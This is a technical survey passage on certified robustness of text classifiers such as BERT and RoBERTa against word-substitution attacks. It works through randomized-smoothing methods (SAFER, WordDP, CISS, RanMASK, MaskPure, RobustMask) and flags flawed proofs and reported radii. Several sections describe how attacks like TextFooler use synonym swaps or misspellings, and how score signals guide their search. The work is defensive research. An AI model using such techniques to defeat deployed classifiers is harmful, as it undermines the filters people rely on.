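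The standard choice for step 4 is the Clopper-Pearson bound. If $k$ of $n$ copies vote for the label, the lower bound $\underline{p}$ is the vote share at which a result of $k$ or more votes would have a probability of exactly $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\,\underline{p}^{\,j}(1-\underline{p})^{n-j} = \alpha$$

If all $n$ copies agree, this simplifies to $\underline{p} = \alpha^{1/n}$. The following bounds have 95% confidence, so $\alpha = 0.05$.

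| Copies | All copies agree | 95% of copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.970 | 0.898 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.937 |
| 10,000 | 0.9997 | 0.946 |

Even a unanimous vote doesn't give a bound of 1, because some copies that weren't drawn might get another label. How much this matters depends on the threshold in step 5. With Gaussian noise, certifying a larger radius requires a vote share closer to 1. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of four standard deviations needs about 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence, even if every copy agrees. With synonym swaps, the required share is often around 75% or 90%, and a few thousand copies are enough unless the vote is close to the threshold.

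The deployed classifier must also take a vote over random copies of the input, because the certificate does not cover a single run of the base classifier. Prediction can use fewer copies than certification. Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds to classify an ImageNet image with 100 copies and 110 seconds to certify one with 100,000. With fewer copies, the vote is more often too close to call, and their classifier abstained on 12% of images at 100 copies, 4% at 1,000 and 1% at 10,000.

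An attacker may therefore be able to make the classifier abstain without violating the certificate. A permitted change might reduce the correct label's true share to just over 50%. The label would still win over all possible copies, as the certificate guarantees, but a vote over a finite sample of them would often end in an abstention. If this is a concern, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying that the label wins by some margin. Whether it is a concern for a spam filter depends on what happens to messages on which the filter abstains.

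### How far a synonym swap can move the vote

Ye and colleagues adapted smoothing to synonym swaps in SAFER. Each word has a sampling set, separate from the synonym table that defines which substitutions the attacker may make. To make a random copy, SAFER independently replaces every word with one drawn uniformly at random from its sampling set. The set includes the original word, so a word with 100 members in its set stays unchanged only 1% of the time.

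For a review that is just the word "superb", the sampling set might be "superb", "great", "excellent" and "fine", while the set for "great" is "great", "excellent", "fine" and "good". If the attacker swaps "superb" for "great", three of the four possible copies stay the same, and the base classifier labels them as before. Only one copy in four is new, so the vote share of any label can change by at most 0.25.

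In general, the overlap of a word $x$ is the share of its sampling set $P_x$ that remains after the most damaging permitted swap:

$$o_x = \min_{x' \in S_x} \frac{|P_x \cap P_{x'}|}{|P_x|}$$

Here $S_x$ contains the word and its synonyms. The formula assumes that synonyms have sampling sets of equal size, so each copy they share is equally likely before and after the swap.

SAFER draws each word independently, so the overlaps multiply. If the attacker can change $R$ words, the worst case is to change the $R$ words with the smallest overlaps. At least $\prod_{j=1}^{R} o_j$ of the copies then remain the same, where $o_1, \dots, o_R$ are those smallest overlaps. The vote share of any label can therefore change by at most

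$$q_X = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{R} o_j$$

The correct label may lose up to $q_X$ and its strongest rival may gain up to $q_X$. The certificate therefore requires the correct label to lead by more than $2q_X$ in the vote on the original text.

Suppose that in "a thin plot with superb acting" the four words with synonyms have overlaps of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, and the attacker may change all four. The product of the overlaps is 0.754, so $q_X$ is about 0.246 and the lead must exceed 0.492. A vote of 95% to 5% for "positive" gives a lead of 0.90, which is enough. After the worst swaps, "positive" would keep at least 70.4% of the votes.

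These figures treat the vote shares as exact. To allow for sampling error, Ye and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler than the Clopper-Pearson bound but slightly looser here. With $n$ copies, $C$ labels and an error rate of $\delta$, they subtract

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta) + \ln C}{2n}}$$

from the measured lead. Their experiments used 5,000 copies and an error rate of 1%, so the deduction is 0.046 for two labels. The review in the example still qualifies easily.

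If ten words in a text each have an overlap of 0.9, the product is only 0.35, so $q_X$ is about 0.65 and the required lead is 1.3. No lead can exceed 1, so even a unanimous vote can't certify the text. More copies won't help, because the problem is the number of changed copies, not sampling error. At an overlap of 0.9, SAFER can handle at most six changeable words without a limit on the number of swaps.

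### Why long reviews can still be certified

IMDB reviews often have hundreds of words, and Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word that has a synonym. Even so, the product of the overlaps is usually not close to 0, because most of the overlaps are exactly 1.

Ye and colleagues build the sampling sets from groups of linked synonyms, such as the one that contains "film", "movie" and "picture". If a group has at most $K$ members, the whole group becomes the sampling set of every member. Swapping "film" for "movie" then doesn't change the possible copies, so the overlap is 1. If the group has more than $K$ members, each word's sampling set contains the $K$ members closest to it by cosine similarity, and neighbouring words have similar but not identical sets. Synonyms are always in the same group, so their sampling sets have the same size, as the theorem requires.

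For small groups of synonyms, this is equivalent to merging each group into one symbol. Merging the large groups would put "good" and "terrible" together. SAFER avoids this, but swaps within the large groups use up some of the permitted change in the vote.

Words without synonyms also have an overlap of 1, so only words from large groups reduce the product. A 300-word review could still qualify if only 30 of its words had overlaps below 1, each equal to 0.98. Its $q_X$ would be about 0.45, but the vote would have to be nearly unanimous.

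$q_X$ depends on the text and the word lists, not on the classifier, so a developer can compute it before training a model and identify the texts that no vote could certify. Under Ye and colleagues' test with 5,000 copies, a text with two possible labels can be certified only if $q_X$ is below about 0.477. They certified 87.35% of IMDB test reviews with BERT, so at least that share must have met this condition.

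### The tightness theorem

Ye and colleagues also prove that the limit $q_X$ is tight. For any vote shares of the correct label and its strongest rival, they construct a base classifier that produces exactly those shares on the original text and loses as many votes as the theorem allows under the worst swaps. It gives the correct label to as many as possible of the copies that disappear after the attack, and the rival label to the copies that replace them.

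No better formula exists for a certifier that uses only the two vote shares on the original text. But a real classifier is unlikely to behave as badly as the formula allows. If BERT labels nearly all the copies of "superb acting" as positive, it will probably do the same for copies of "great acting", including ones it has not classified before. SAFER can't use this because it treats the model as a black box.

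Ye and colleagues call SAFER "structure-free" because certification uses only the labels that the base classifier assigns to the copies, not its weights, number of layers or tokenizer. A substitute that splits into several subword tokens therefore doesn't complicate certification. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) favors randomized smoothing for large models for the same reason.

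Good results still require some training. Ye and colleagues trained their base classifiers on randomly altered texts, adjusting only the top layer for BERT. A customer who can query a model but not retrain it could still compute certificates, though probably fewer.

### Results for SAFER

Ye and colleagues tested SAFER on 1,250 IMDB reviews and 6,500 Amazon reviews, which have five possible ratings. For comparison, they trained the two earlier methods based on interval bound propagation. The table shows certified accuracy with no limit on the number of swaps.

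| Method | Network | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Jia and colleagues | CNN | 79.74% | 14.00% |
| IBP, Huang and colleagues (2019) | CNN | 78.74% | 12.36% |
| SAFER | CNN | 81.16% | 24.92% |
| SAFER | Character-level CNN | 82.03% | not reported |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.35% | not reported |

With a CNN on IMDB, SAFER's lead over interval bounds is 1.4 points, or about 18 reviews, which could be chance. The stronger argument for SAFER is that it also works with BERT, which accounts for most of the improvement. Even for the character-level CNN, the certificates cover only synonym swaps, not typos.

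The Amazon result is a large relative improvement, but a certified accuracy of 24.92% is of little practical use. If the five ratings were equally common, a program that gave every review the same rating would have a certified accuracy of 20%.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the smoothed BERT's accuracy under TextFooler must be at least 87.35%. That holds only if the attack uses only synonyms covered by the certificate, and TextFooler normally allows much looser substitutions.

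The main setting to choose is $K$, the maximum size of a sampling set. Ye and colleagues varied it for the CNN on IMDB:

| $K$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 |

A larger $K$ increases the overlaps, so more of the correct predictions get certificates. But the random copies also contain words less related to the original ones, and eventually the base classifier can't classify the reviews reliably. Clean accuracy barely drops up to $K = 100$. At $K = 1{,}000$, almost every correct prediction is certified, but about a third of the predictions are wrong.

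The best $K$ depends on the synonym table, and a table with more links between words makes the trade-off worse. A developer who adds links to cover more attacks can therefore expect to lose clean accuracy, certified accuracy or both.

### Why the overlap can't be left out

*CluCERT* (2025) also replaces words with synonyms at random, and uses GPT-3.5 as its base classifier. It hides randomly chosen words and fills each gap with a word similar to the hidden one, mostly from WordNet. Its proof assumes that if the attacker has changed only hidden words, the filled-in copies of the original and altered texts are the same.

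That isn't true, because the method fills the gap with a synonym of the hidden word, so the fill-in doesn't depend only on the visible words. If the attacker changes "superb" to "great", the gap may be filled with a synonym of "great" that isn't on the list for "superb". The two texts can then produce different copies even when the changed word is hidden. SAFER's overlap term accounts for this difference, while CluCERT's formula doesn't.

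CluCERT's formula also includes a factor for how often the prediction changes when an altered word stays visible. The proof requires the largest possible value of this factor, but the implementation approximates it by the measured vote share, assuming that the two are roughly independent. An attacker has a strong incentive to choose words for which that assumption fails, so CluCERT's reported radii are better understood as estimates of robustness than as certificates.

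### A certificate from differential privacy

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) derives a certificate from a different theory, differential privacy, which is a way to publish statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person. It adds randomness so that changing one record can multiply the probability of any output by at most $e^\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy.

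WordDP treats a text as the database and its words as the records. If the randomised classifier satisfies the privacy condition for every pair of texts that the attacker can reach, each label's average score can rise or fall by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. The correct label's score could shrink by that factor while the score of the highest-scoring other label grows by it, so the certificate requires the first score to be more than $e^{2\varepsilon}$ times the second. With two labels whose scores sum to 1, the correct label needs more than 73% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, 88% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 95% at $\varepsilon = 1.5$. On IMDB, the share of certified reviews fell to nearly zero at about $\varepsilon = 1.5$.

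To satisfy the privacy condition, WordDP uses the exponential mechanism, a standard tool for private choices among discrete options. The mechanism gives an altered text a higher probability when the model's scores on it are close to those for the input. Computing these probabilities exactly would require running the model on every text in the perturbation set, so WordDP draws texts uniformly and weights each one when it averages the scores. This takes only $n + 1$ runs of the model for $n$ samples.

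WordDP's certificate is meant to cover up to $L$ synonym swaps. It relies on the strong assumption that all the synonyms of a word share one synonym set. Every overlap in SAFER would then be 1, so even if the attacker could change every word, the original and altered texts would have the same distribution of random copies. SAFER could therefore certify any winning label. WordDP requires a much larger lead in the same situation because its weights depend on the text it receives.

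The argument is also less secure when $L$ is smaller than the number of words that have synonyms. The privacy condition requires the original and altered texts to have the same candidates. But a text that is $L$ swaps from the original may be up to $2L$ swaps from the altered version, so WordDP could draw it for one and not the other. The confidence interval is also too narrow, because it is the usual one for scores between 0 and 1, but WordDP multiplies the scores by weights greater than 1.

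Wang and colleagues (2021) tested WordDP with a small LSTM on IMDB and AG News, using the PWWS attack. They report an accuracy of 97.2% on IMDB, compared with 72.7% for SAFER, 72.2% for interval bounds and 82.3% for an uncertified defence. The 97.2% covers only the attacked texts whose original versions WordDP could certify, so it isn't certified accuracy. The figures for interval bounds and the uncertified defence include every attacked text.

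The same measure on AG News was surprisingly low, at 71.9%. WordDP classified nearly all unaltered texts correctly, yet more than a quarter of the attacked versions of certified texts got the wrong label. This may be because PWWS made swaps that the certificate doesn't cover, since it also replaces names with other names. SAFER, whose proof doesn't have WordDP's gaps, had a similar result of 64.7%, which supports this explanation but doesn't rule out invalid WordDP certificates.

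WordDP was much faster than SAFER in these tests, taking 6.25 seconds per IMDB review against SAFER's 230.35, and 3.21 seconds per AG News item against 96.68. Wang and colleagues (2021) attribute the difference to the time SAFER spends comparing sampling sets. This work seems avoidable, since a word's smallest overlap is the same in every text and a program could compute it once and store it.

### Smoothing in a learned space

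SAFER's random copies have to be texts, and when many words are linked as synonyms, those texts become poor versions of the original. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*. Their method, Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing (CISS), adds Gaussian noise to a vector that represents the text.

A shallow CNN, the encoder, turns the text into the vector. CISS adds noise to many copies of the vector, and a small decoder network passes each one on to BERT, which classifies it. Cohen and colleagues' theorem then applies to the vector. If the winning label's vote share is at least $\underline{p} > 0.5$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the label can't change while the vector moves by less than

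$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. For example, it turns 95% into 1.645.

By itself this guarantee covers only movements of the vector, and an attacker changes words. CISS connects the two by applying Jia and colleagues' interval bound propagation to the encoder. This gives a lower bound $\ell_i$ and an upper bound $u_i$ for every coordinate $s_i$ of the vector. The farthest that any combination of permitted swaps can move the vector is at most

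$$\hat{R} = \sqrt{\sum_i \max(u_i - s_i,\; s_i - \ell_i)^2}$$

CISS certifies the text if $\hat{R}$ is no larger than $R$. The guarantee then covers every text that the synonym table allows, however many words are swapped, because each of those texts has a vector within the certified distance.

For instance, if the vector has three coordinates that swaps can move by at most 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, then $\hat{R}$ is about 1.41. With $\sigma = 1$, a vote share of 95% gives a radius of 1.645, which is larger than $\hat{R}$, so the text is certified. A share of 90% gives a radius of only 1.28, which is too small.

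This works with BERT because the interval bounds, which become useless in deep networks, only have to pass through a shallow encoder. BERT comes after the noise, and the certificate depends on BERT only through its votes. Zhao and colleagues also tried interval bounds on the whole of BERT and obtained no usable result.

Training adds a penalty whenever $\hat{R}$ isn't smaller than $R$ by a set margin. The encoder learns to give synonyms similar vectors, and BERT learns to classify noisy vectors. In a test with fewer samples, reducing the penalty's weight from 4 to 0.25 lowered certified accuracy from 75.25% to 48.13% on IMDB and from 90.47% to 73.38% on Yelp. Certified accuracy on Yelp stayed between 90.14% and 90.47% as the noise level $\sigma$ varied from 0.5 to 4, since the encoder can spread its vectors out to match the noise.

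In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues used 30,000 noisy copies per text and an error rate of 0.1%. All the methods had to withstand any number of swaps from Jia and colleagues' synonym table, without the language-model filter. Accuracy under attack was measured with ASCC, which searches mixtures of substitutes and converts the result back into words.

| Method | Yelp, certified | Yelp, under attack | IMDB, certified | IMDB, under attack |
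|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP with a CNN | 83.81% | 84.45% | 68.60% | 74.80% |
| SAFER with BERT | 80.63% | 80.63% | 69.20% | 69.20% |
| CISS with BERT | 90.58% | 91.72% | 76.45% | 78.29% |

Zhao and colleagues improve on the better of the two earlier methods by about 7 points on both datasets. SAFER's 69.20% on IMDB is far below the 87.35% in its own paper, apparently mainly because this table links many more words. Zhao and colleagues report that SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% when they increased the random changes enough to gain robustness, because unrelated words ended up in the same sampling sets. Large sampling sets might also explain why SAFER's certified accuracy equals its accuracy under attack, since swapping synonyms has no effect on the vote if every pair of synonyms shares a set.

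Unlike SAFER, which is structure-free, CISS can't be put around a finished model, because it needs an encoder that interval bounds can handle and BERT has to learn to read the decoder's output. All the information BERT gets about the text also has to pass through the shallow encoder, which may limit accuracy on tasks harder than sentiment classification.

Zhao and colleagues explain the method in causal terms. Professional critics, for example, may use more jargon and also give harsher reviews. A classifier might then treat jargon as a sign of a negative review, and an attacker could exploit that by adding jargon to a positive one. Zhao and colleagues think noise in the vector space removes such misleading associations. The certificate doesn't depend on this interpretation, because the proof needs only the interval bounds and the theorem about Gaussian noise.

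The causal argument suggests that CISS might resist attacks it was not trained for. Zhao and colleagues tested this by combining word swaps with paraphrases or with inserted, deleted and repeated words. On Yelp, CISS scored 80.7% with paraphrases and 83.1% with the other edits, compared with 73.7% and 75.3% for interval bounds. These figures are accuracy under attack, although the paper's table labels them as certified accuracy. The certificate covers only substitutions from the synonym table.

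## Smoothing by random masking

The synonym certificates from SAFER, WordDP and CISS cover only substitutions from a synonym table, so they don't apply if an attacker writes "sup3rb" for "superb". Random masking needs no table, and its certificates cover any replacement words as long as the number of changed words is limited. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over copies of the text in which most words are hidden. If an attacker changes five words of a news story, the copies that hide all five stay the same, whatever the new words are.

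The idea comes from work on images. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) certifies image classifiers against an attacker who may change a few pixels in any way. Its base classifier sees only $k$ randomly chosen pixels of each image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, keeping about 45 pixels gave the best certificates. The smoothed classifier classified 96.72% of images correctly, with a median certified radius of 8 pixels. With 5 pixels, it could rarely recognise the digit. With 100, its accuracy rose to 98.75%, but the median radius fell to 4 because the base classifier saw an altered pixel more often.

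Hiding pixels works better than replacing them with random colours, the method Lee and colleagues used at about the same time. In a randomly recoloured image, the network can't distinguish genuine pixels from replaced ones. Levine and Feizi estimate that a masked copy of an ImageNet-sized image carries more than twice as much information about the original as a recoloured copy, even with slightly fewer genuine pixels. Their median certified radius on MNIST was 8 pixels, against 4 for Lee and colleagues.

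Zeng and colleagues adapted the method to text and called it RanMASK. BERT and RoBERTa suit it well because they were trained to predict hidden words, so they already have a symbol for a missing word and some ability to process text with gaps. The base classifier still needs fine-tuning on texts masked at the rate used at prediction time.

### How often a changed word stays visible

Suppose a text has $h$ words and each copy keeps $k$ of them, chosen uniformly at random. There are $\binom{h}{k}$ equally likely choices. If the attacker changes $d$ words, $\binom{h-d}{k}$ of these choices keep only unchanged words. The chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is therefore

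$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{h-d}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}$$

If a masked copy hides every changed word, it is identical for the original and altered texts, so the base classifier gives it the same label. The vote share of any label can therefore fall by at most $\Delta$. The corresponding limit in SAFER is $q_X$, but $\Delta$ depends only on $h$, $k$ and $d$.

For a 40-word text with 4 words kept and 5 changed, $\binom{35}{4} = 52{,}360$ of the $\binom{40}{4} = 91{,}390$ possible copies hide all the changes. That is 57.3%, so $\Delta$ is 0.427. If $p$ is the correct label's vote share, Levine and Feizi certify an input when

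$$p - \Delta > 0.5$$

because the label then keeps a majority after any attack. In this example the vote share must exceed 92.7%. In practice $p$ is the lower confidence bound that smoothing methods compute from a sample of copies.

The theorem assumes that the attack leaves the text's length unchanged. Zeng and colleagues suggest covering insertions by adding a blank symbol to the original wherever the attacker inserts a word. But a certificate for a padded text covers insertions only at the padded position, so covering one insertion anywhere in a 40-word text would take 41 certificates. Zeng and colleagues concede that RanMASK gives no certificate against deletions.

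### The beta factor

Zeng and colleagues try to tighten this rule. An attacker can take votes away from a label only if the label had them. If 80% of the copies that show a changed position originally voted for the correct label, the attack can cost that label at most $0.8\Delta$. They call this share $\beta$:

$$\beta = P\big(\text{the copy votes for the label} \;\big|\; \text{it shows at least one changed position}\big)$$

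The probability refers to copies of the original text. The condition for a certificate becomes $p - \beta\Delta > 0.5$, which is Levine and Feizi's rule when $\beta = 1$.

The theorem is correct, but $\beta$ depends on the positions the attacker changes, which the defender doesn't know. RanMASK therefore uses the overall vote share $p$ in place of $\beta$, so the condition becomes $p(1-\Delta) > 0.5$. For the 40-word text with five changes, this lowers the required vote share from 92.7% to 87.3%. The table gives the required shares for other numbers of changes.

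| Changed words | Chance that one is visible | Vote share needed, $\beta = 1$ | Vote share needed, $\beta = p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 0.192 | 69.2% | 61.9% |
| 3 | 0.277 | 77.7% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 0.355 | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 0.427 | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 0.493 | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| 7 | 0.552 | impossible | impossible |

### Attackers don't pick positions at random

An experiment by Zeng and colleagues supports using the vote share in place of $\beta$. For each text, they drew 200 random sets of positions, estimated $\beta$ for each set from 10,000 random masks, and averaged the results. The averages were almost identical to the vote shares on both datasets, whatever the masking rate.

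Symmetry guarantees this agreement. Every copy shows the same number of words, so every copy is equally likely to show a position from a randomly drawn set. Averaging $\beta$ over random sets therefore gives every copy equal weight. The result equals $p$ exactly for any text and any classifier, so the experiment provides no evidence about the positions an attacker would choose.

A small example shows how the rule can fail. If each copy of the ten-word review "the film has a thin plot but really superb acting" shows two words, there are 45 possible copies, and "superb" is visible in 9 of them. If the classifier labels all 9 "positive", along with 22 of the other 36, the vote share for "positive" is 31/45, or 0.689.

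For one changed word, $\Delta$ is 0.2. RanMASK's rule computes $0.689 \times 0.8 = 0.551$, which is above 0.5, and certifies the review against any change to one word. If an attacker misspells "superb" and the base classifier labels every copy that shows the misspelling as negative, only 22 of the 45 copies are still labeled "positive". The smoothed classifier then changes its label, so the certificate is false.

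With $\beta = 1$ the calculation is $0.689 - 0.2 = 0.489$, and the rule correctly gives no certificate. The true $\beta$ for the position of "superb" is 1, because every copy that shows the word is classified as "positive". For the other nine positions, $\beta$ averages 0.654. The mean over all ten is 0.689, which equals the vote share, but an attacker can choose the position with the highest $\beta$.

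No value of $\beta$ below 1 is safe if the certificate is computed from the vote share alone. Whenever RanMASK's rule certifies a text, $\Delta$ is below 0.5 and $p$ is above 0.5, so the label could have won every copy that shows a changed word. The definition of $\beta$ allows it to equal 1, although Zeng and colleagues write that it is far below 1 by definition.

The error is limited, though, because the vote shares the two rules require never differ by more than 8.6 percentage points, and the difference vanishes as the vote becomes unanimous. Many texts that RanMASK certifies would also qualify under the stricter rule, and the others may still be robust, but there is no proof that they are.

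A defender can use the idea behind $\beta$ soundly by checking every set of $d$ positions an attacker might choose. For each set, the defender computes the share of all sampled copies that hide the whole set and vote for the correct label. If this share is above 0.5 for every set, no change to $d$ words can overturn the majority. The check requires no further runs of the model, but the statistical test must allow for many estimates at once. A 40-word text has 658,008 sets of five positions. With 5,000 copies and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires deducting about 0.04 from each estimated share to cover all the sets. For six changes to a 230-word review, there are about 190 billion sets, so using $\beta = 1$ is more practical.

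### Accuracy and certified radius at each masking rate

Zeng and colleagues certified 1,000 texts each from AG News and SST-2, using RoBERTa, 5,000 copies per text and 95% confidence. They report the median certified radius, the largest number of changed words for which at least half of the test texts are classified correctly and certified. The table's fourth column, which is not from their paper, gives the largest radius the theorem allows for a 40-word text, about the average length in AG News, if the vote is unanimous.

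| Masking rate | AG News, clean accuracy | AG News, reported median radius | Limit for 40 words | SST-2, clean accuracy | SST-2, reported median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 0 | 89.3% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 1 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 | 49.6% | none |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | 11 | not reported | not reported |

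The highest reported medians are 5 words on AG News, which requires a masking rate of at least 90%, and 2 words on SST-2, which requires at least 70%. At 90% masking on SST-2, the base classifier's accuracy is 49.6%, no better than guessing between two labels.

Some of these medians are impossible. At a masking rate of 40%, a changed word is visible in about 60% of the copies. An attacker who changes one word could therefore flip about 60% of the votes, so even a unanimous vote can't guarantee a majority, yet the reported median radius is 1. SST-2 at 20% masking has the same problem, since a changed word is visible in 80% of the copies and the reported median is also 1.

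The likely cause is an off-by-one error. Zeng and colleagues' published certification procedure increases $d$ until the test fails and then returns that $d$, which is one more than the last value that passed. Subtracting 1 from every reported median removes the contradictions in the table. It also fits the results of Huang and colleagues (2024), who reran RanMASK with RoBERTa on AG News and found a median radius of 2 words at 80% masking, where the original table has 3.

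If this explanation is right, the median on AG News at 90% masking is four words under RanMASK's own rule. A 40-word story that passes the test at four words and fails at five has a vote share between about 78% and 87%. With $\beta = 1$, most of that range certifies three words, and only shares above 85.5% certify four. Three or four words is therefore more defensible than five. The same correction reduces the SST-2 figure to at most one word.

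The limit column also shows why the masking rate must be so high. For long texts, the chance that a copy hides all $d$ changed words is roughly the masking rate raised to the power $d$, and it must exceed one half. A rate of 90% allows at most 6 changes and a rate of 95% at most 13, however long the text is. To certify ten changes, the method must hide more than 93% of the words, so the base classifier sees fewer than one word in 15. Certifying changes to a fixed percentage of the words would require a masking rate that approaches 100% as texts get longer.

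This weakens a comparison that Zeng and colleagues make with images. Five words are 11.62% of an average AG News story, while eight pixels are 1.02% of an MNIST image, and they credit the difference to the $\beta$ factor. But $\beta$ saves at most 8.6 points in the vote share, which can't account for a tenfold difference. The limit on the number of changes hardly depends on length, so it is a larger percentage of a shorter input.

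The fall in accuracy at high masking rates also limits the radius. At 95% masking, the theorem would allow 11 changed words in a 40-word story, but each masked copy keeps only two words. The base classifier's predictions vary too much between copies for the higher limit to help, and the reported median radius stays at 5.

### Why sentiment suffers more than topic

Film reviews often contain fewer clues to their label than news stories do, so masking is more likely to hide all of them. If only one word of a review reveals the opinion and each copy hides 90% of the words, 90% of the copies contain only neutral words. At the same masking rate, each copy of a 40-word sports story shows four words. If 15 of the 40 words point to the topic, 86% of the copies show at least one of them.

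Zeng and colleagues make the same point with a sentence whose only positive word is "love". When the masking rate is below 50%, most copies keep the word and the vote is correct, but no certificate is possible because a changed word would also appear in more than half of the copies. Above 50%, most copies mask "love", so the vote can be wrong.

A text whose label depends on one word can't be certified at any masking rate. To certify a label against a change to a given word, a sound rule requires more than half of all the masked copies to hide that word and still vote for the label, so the rest of the text must be enough to identify the label.

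Text length might also explain the weaker results on SST-2, whose texts are about half as long as those in AG News. The rerun by Huang and colleagues (2024) separates the two explanations fairly well because it includes film reviews and emails of nearly equal length. They certified each text with 4,000 copies and tried masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%. The table shows the rate they selected for each dataset.

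| Dataset | Average words | Masking rate | Clean accuracy without smoothing | Clean accuracy with RanMASK | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, topic | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.91% | 2 |
| IMDB, sentiment | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 86.87% | 2 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.65% | 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 97.91% | 6 |
| SatNews, unreliable news | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 90.10% | 7 |

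At the same masking rate and almost the same length, the median radius is 2 words for film reviews and 6 for emails. Six is the largest radius that 90% masking allows at this length, so a stronger base classifier could not increase the radius for at least half of the emails. For film reviews, the vote is the main limit on the radius. Smoothing also lowers clean accuracy by 6.6 points on IMDB but only 0.4 on spam.

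Random masking works better on longer texts when the extra words add evidence for the correct label. In tests by Zeng and colleagues at 90% masking, accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack rose from 30.4% for stories of 11 to 20 words to 66.3% for those with more than 50. The shortest stories also lost the most clean accuracy, falling to 80.0% from 93.1% with ordinary RoBERTa. On SST-2, with 30% masking, accuracy under attack stayed between 12% and 15% at every length, probably because longer sentences don't contain many more sentiment words.

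### Votes can mislead an attack

RanMASK also does well in attack experiments, although part of its advantage comes from how the attacks work. TextFooler's greedy search relies on small drops in the model's score for the correct label. If the model returns the share of votes and nearly every copy votes the same way, a single change may have no visible effect on the score, leaving the search with nothing to guide its next step. Averaging the base classifier's scores instead reveals small changes that the attack can use.

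The difference is large when few words are hidden. Zeng and colleagues attacked BERT on AG News with both ways of combining the copies.

| Masking rate | Accuracy under TextFooler, votes | Accuracy under TextFooler, averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68.6% | 13.2% |
| 90% | 51.9% | 47.3% |

Masking 5% of the words leaves a changed word visible in 95% of the copies, so no certificate is possible. This rate looks better when judged by votes, but accuracy under attack falls sharply once the attacker gets a useful signal. SAFER's accuracy drops from 78.6% to 26.1% in the same comparison. Zeng and colleagues sensibly recommend using averaged scores to test defences.

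For SST-2, Zeng and colleagues also tried masking words more often when a language model scored them as a poor fit for their context. This raised accuracy under TextFooler from 12.9% to 23.4% at 30% masking, but the theorem no longer applies. It requires every position to be equally likely to stay visible, and the attacker's words now affect which positions the method masks.

*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* by Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) presents RSMI, which uses the model's gradients to find the words that most influence the prediction and masks some of them. It also adds Gaussian noise inside the network. With BERT on IMDB, RSMI raised accuracy under TextFooler attacks from 5.9% to 56.4%, while the version without masking reached 34.9%.

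RSMI's theorem gives a radius measured as Euclidean distance between continuous inputs, not as the number of words an attacker may change. A certificate for word substitutions would also need a bound on how far they can move the vectors, as in CISS. The theorem covers the noise but not the gradient-guided masks, which can change when a word changes. The gains that Moon and colleagues report are therefore evidence of resistance to particular attacks, not certified accuracy.

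### Filling the gaps before classification

*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) suits defenders who prefer not to retrain the classifier on masked text. It hides random words in copies of the input, uses a language model to fill the gaps, and passes the completed copies to an ordinary BERT classifier. It fine-tunes only the model that fills the gaps.

The masking theorem still holds when a language model fills in the hidden words, provided the filling is deterministic. The model receives only the visible words, so when every changed word is hidden, it produces the same completed copy from the original and the altered text. CluCERT lacks this property because its replacements depend on the hidden words.

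But Gietz and Kalita also replace $\beta$ with the vote share, so their certificates have the same gap as RanMASK's. Their table also lists impossible radii, such as a median of 1 on AG News at 10% masking, where a changed word is visible in 90% of the copies. They conclude that MaskPure at 10% masking matches RanMASK at 40%, but the two match only in that neither can certify a single change. At 60% masking they report a radius of 2 with a clean accuracy of 94.0%, but the theorem allows at most 1 for a story of average length.

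MaskPure performs best under attack with 11 copies and a masking rate of 30%. On AG News, its accuracy under TextFooler was 84.0% when it returned only the winning label and 53.5% when it averaged the scores. The theorem can't certify this version of the classifier because a changed word is visible in about 70% of the copies. Gietz and Kalita describe MaskPure as both certifiably robust and strong against attacks, but the two claims apply to different masking rates.

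### Masking for search rankings

*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies masking to search engines. The search engine first retrieves candidate documents for a query, and a neural network then ranks them by relevance. An attacker edits a document to move it up the list. The certificate is supposed to guarantee that no document ranked below position $K$ can enter the top $K$ after changes to at most $R$ of its words.

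The smoothed ranker scores a document by its average relevance over masked copies. If the document at position $K$ outscores the next one by more than an attack can raise a document's score, the top $K$ is safe. Each copy's score lies between 0 and 1, and an attack affects only the copies that show a changed word, so the average can rise by at most $\Delta$, or by $\beta\Delta$ if $\beta$ is the average score of the affected copies after the attack.

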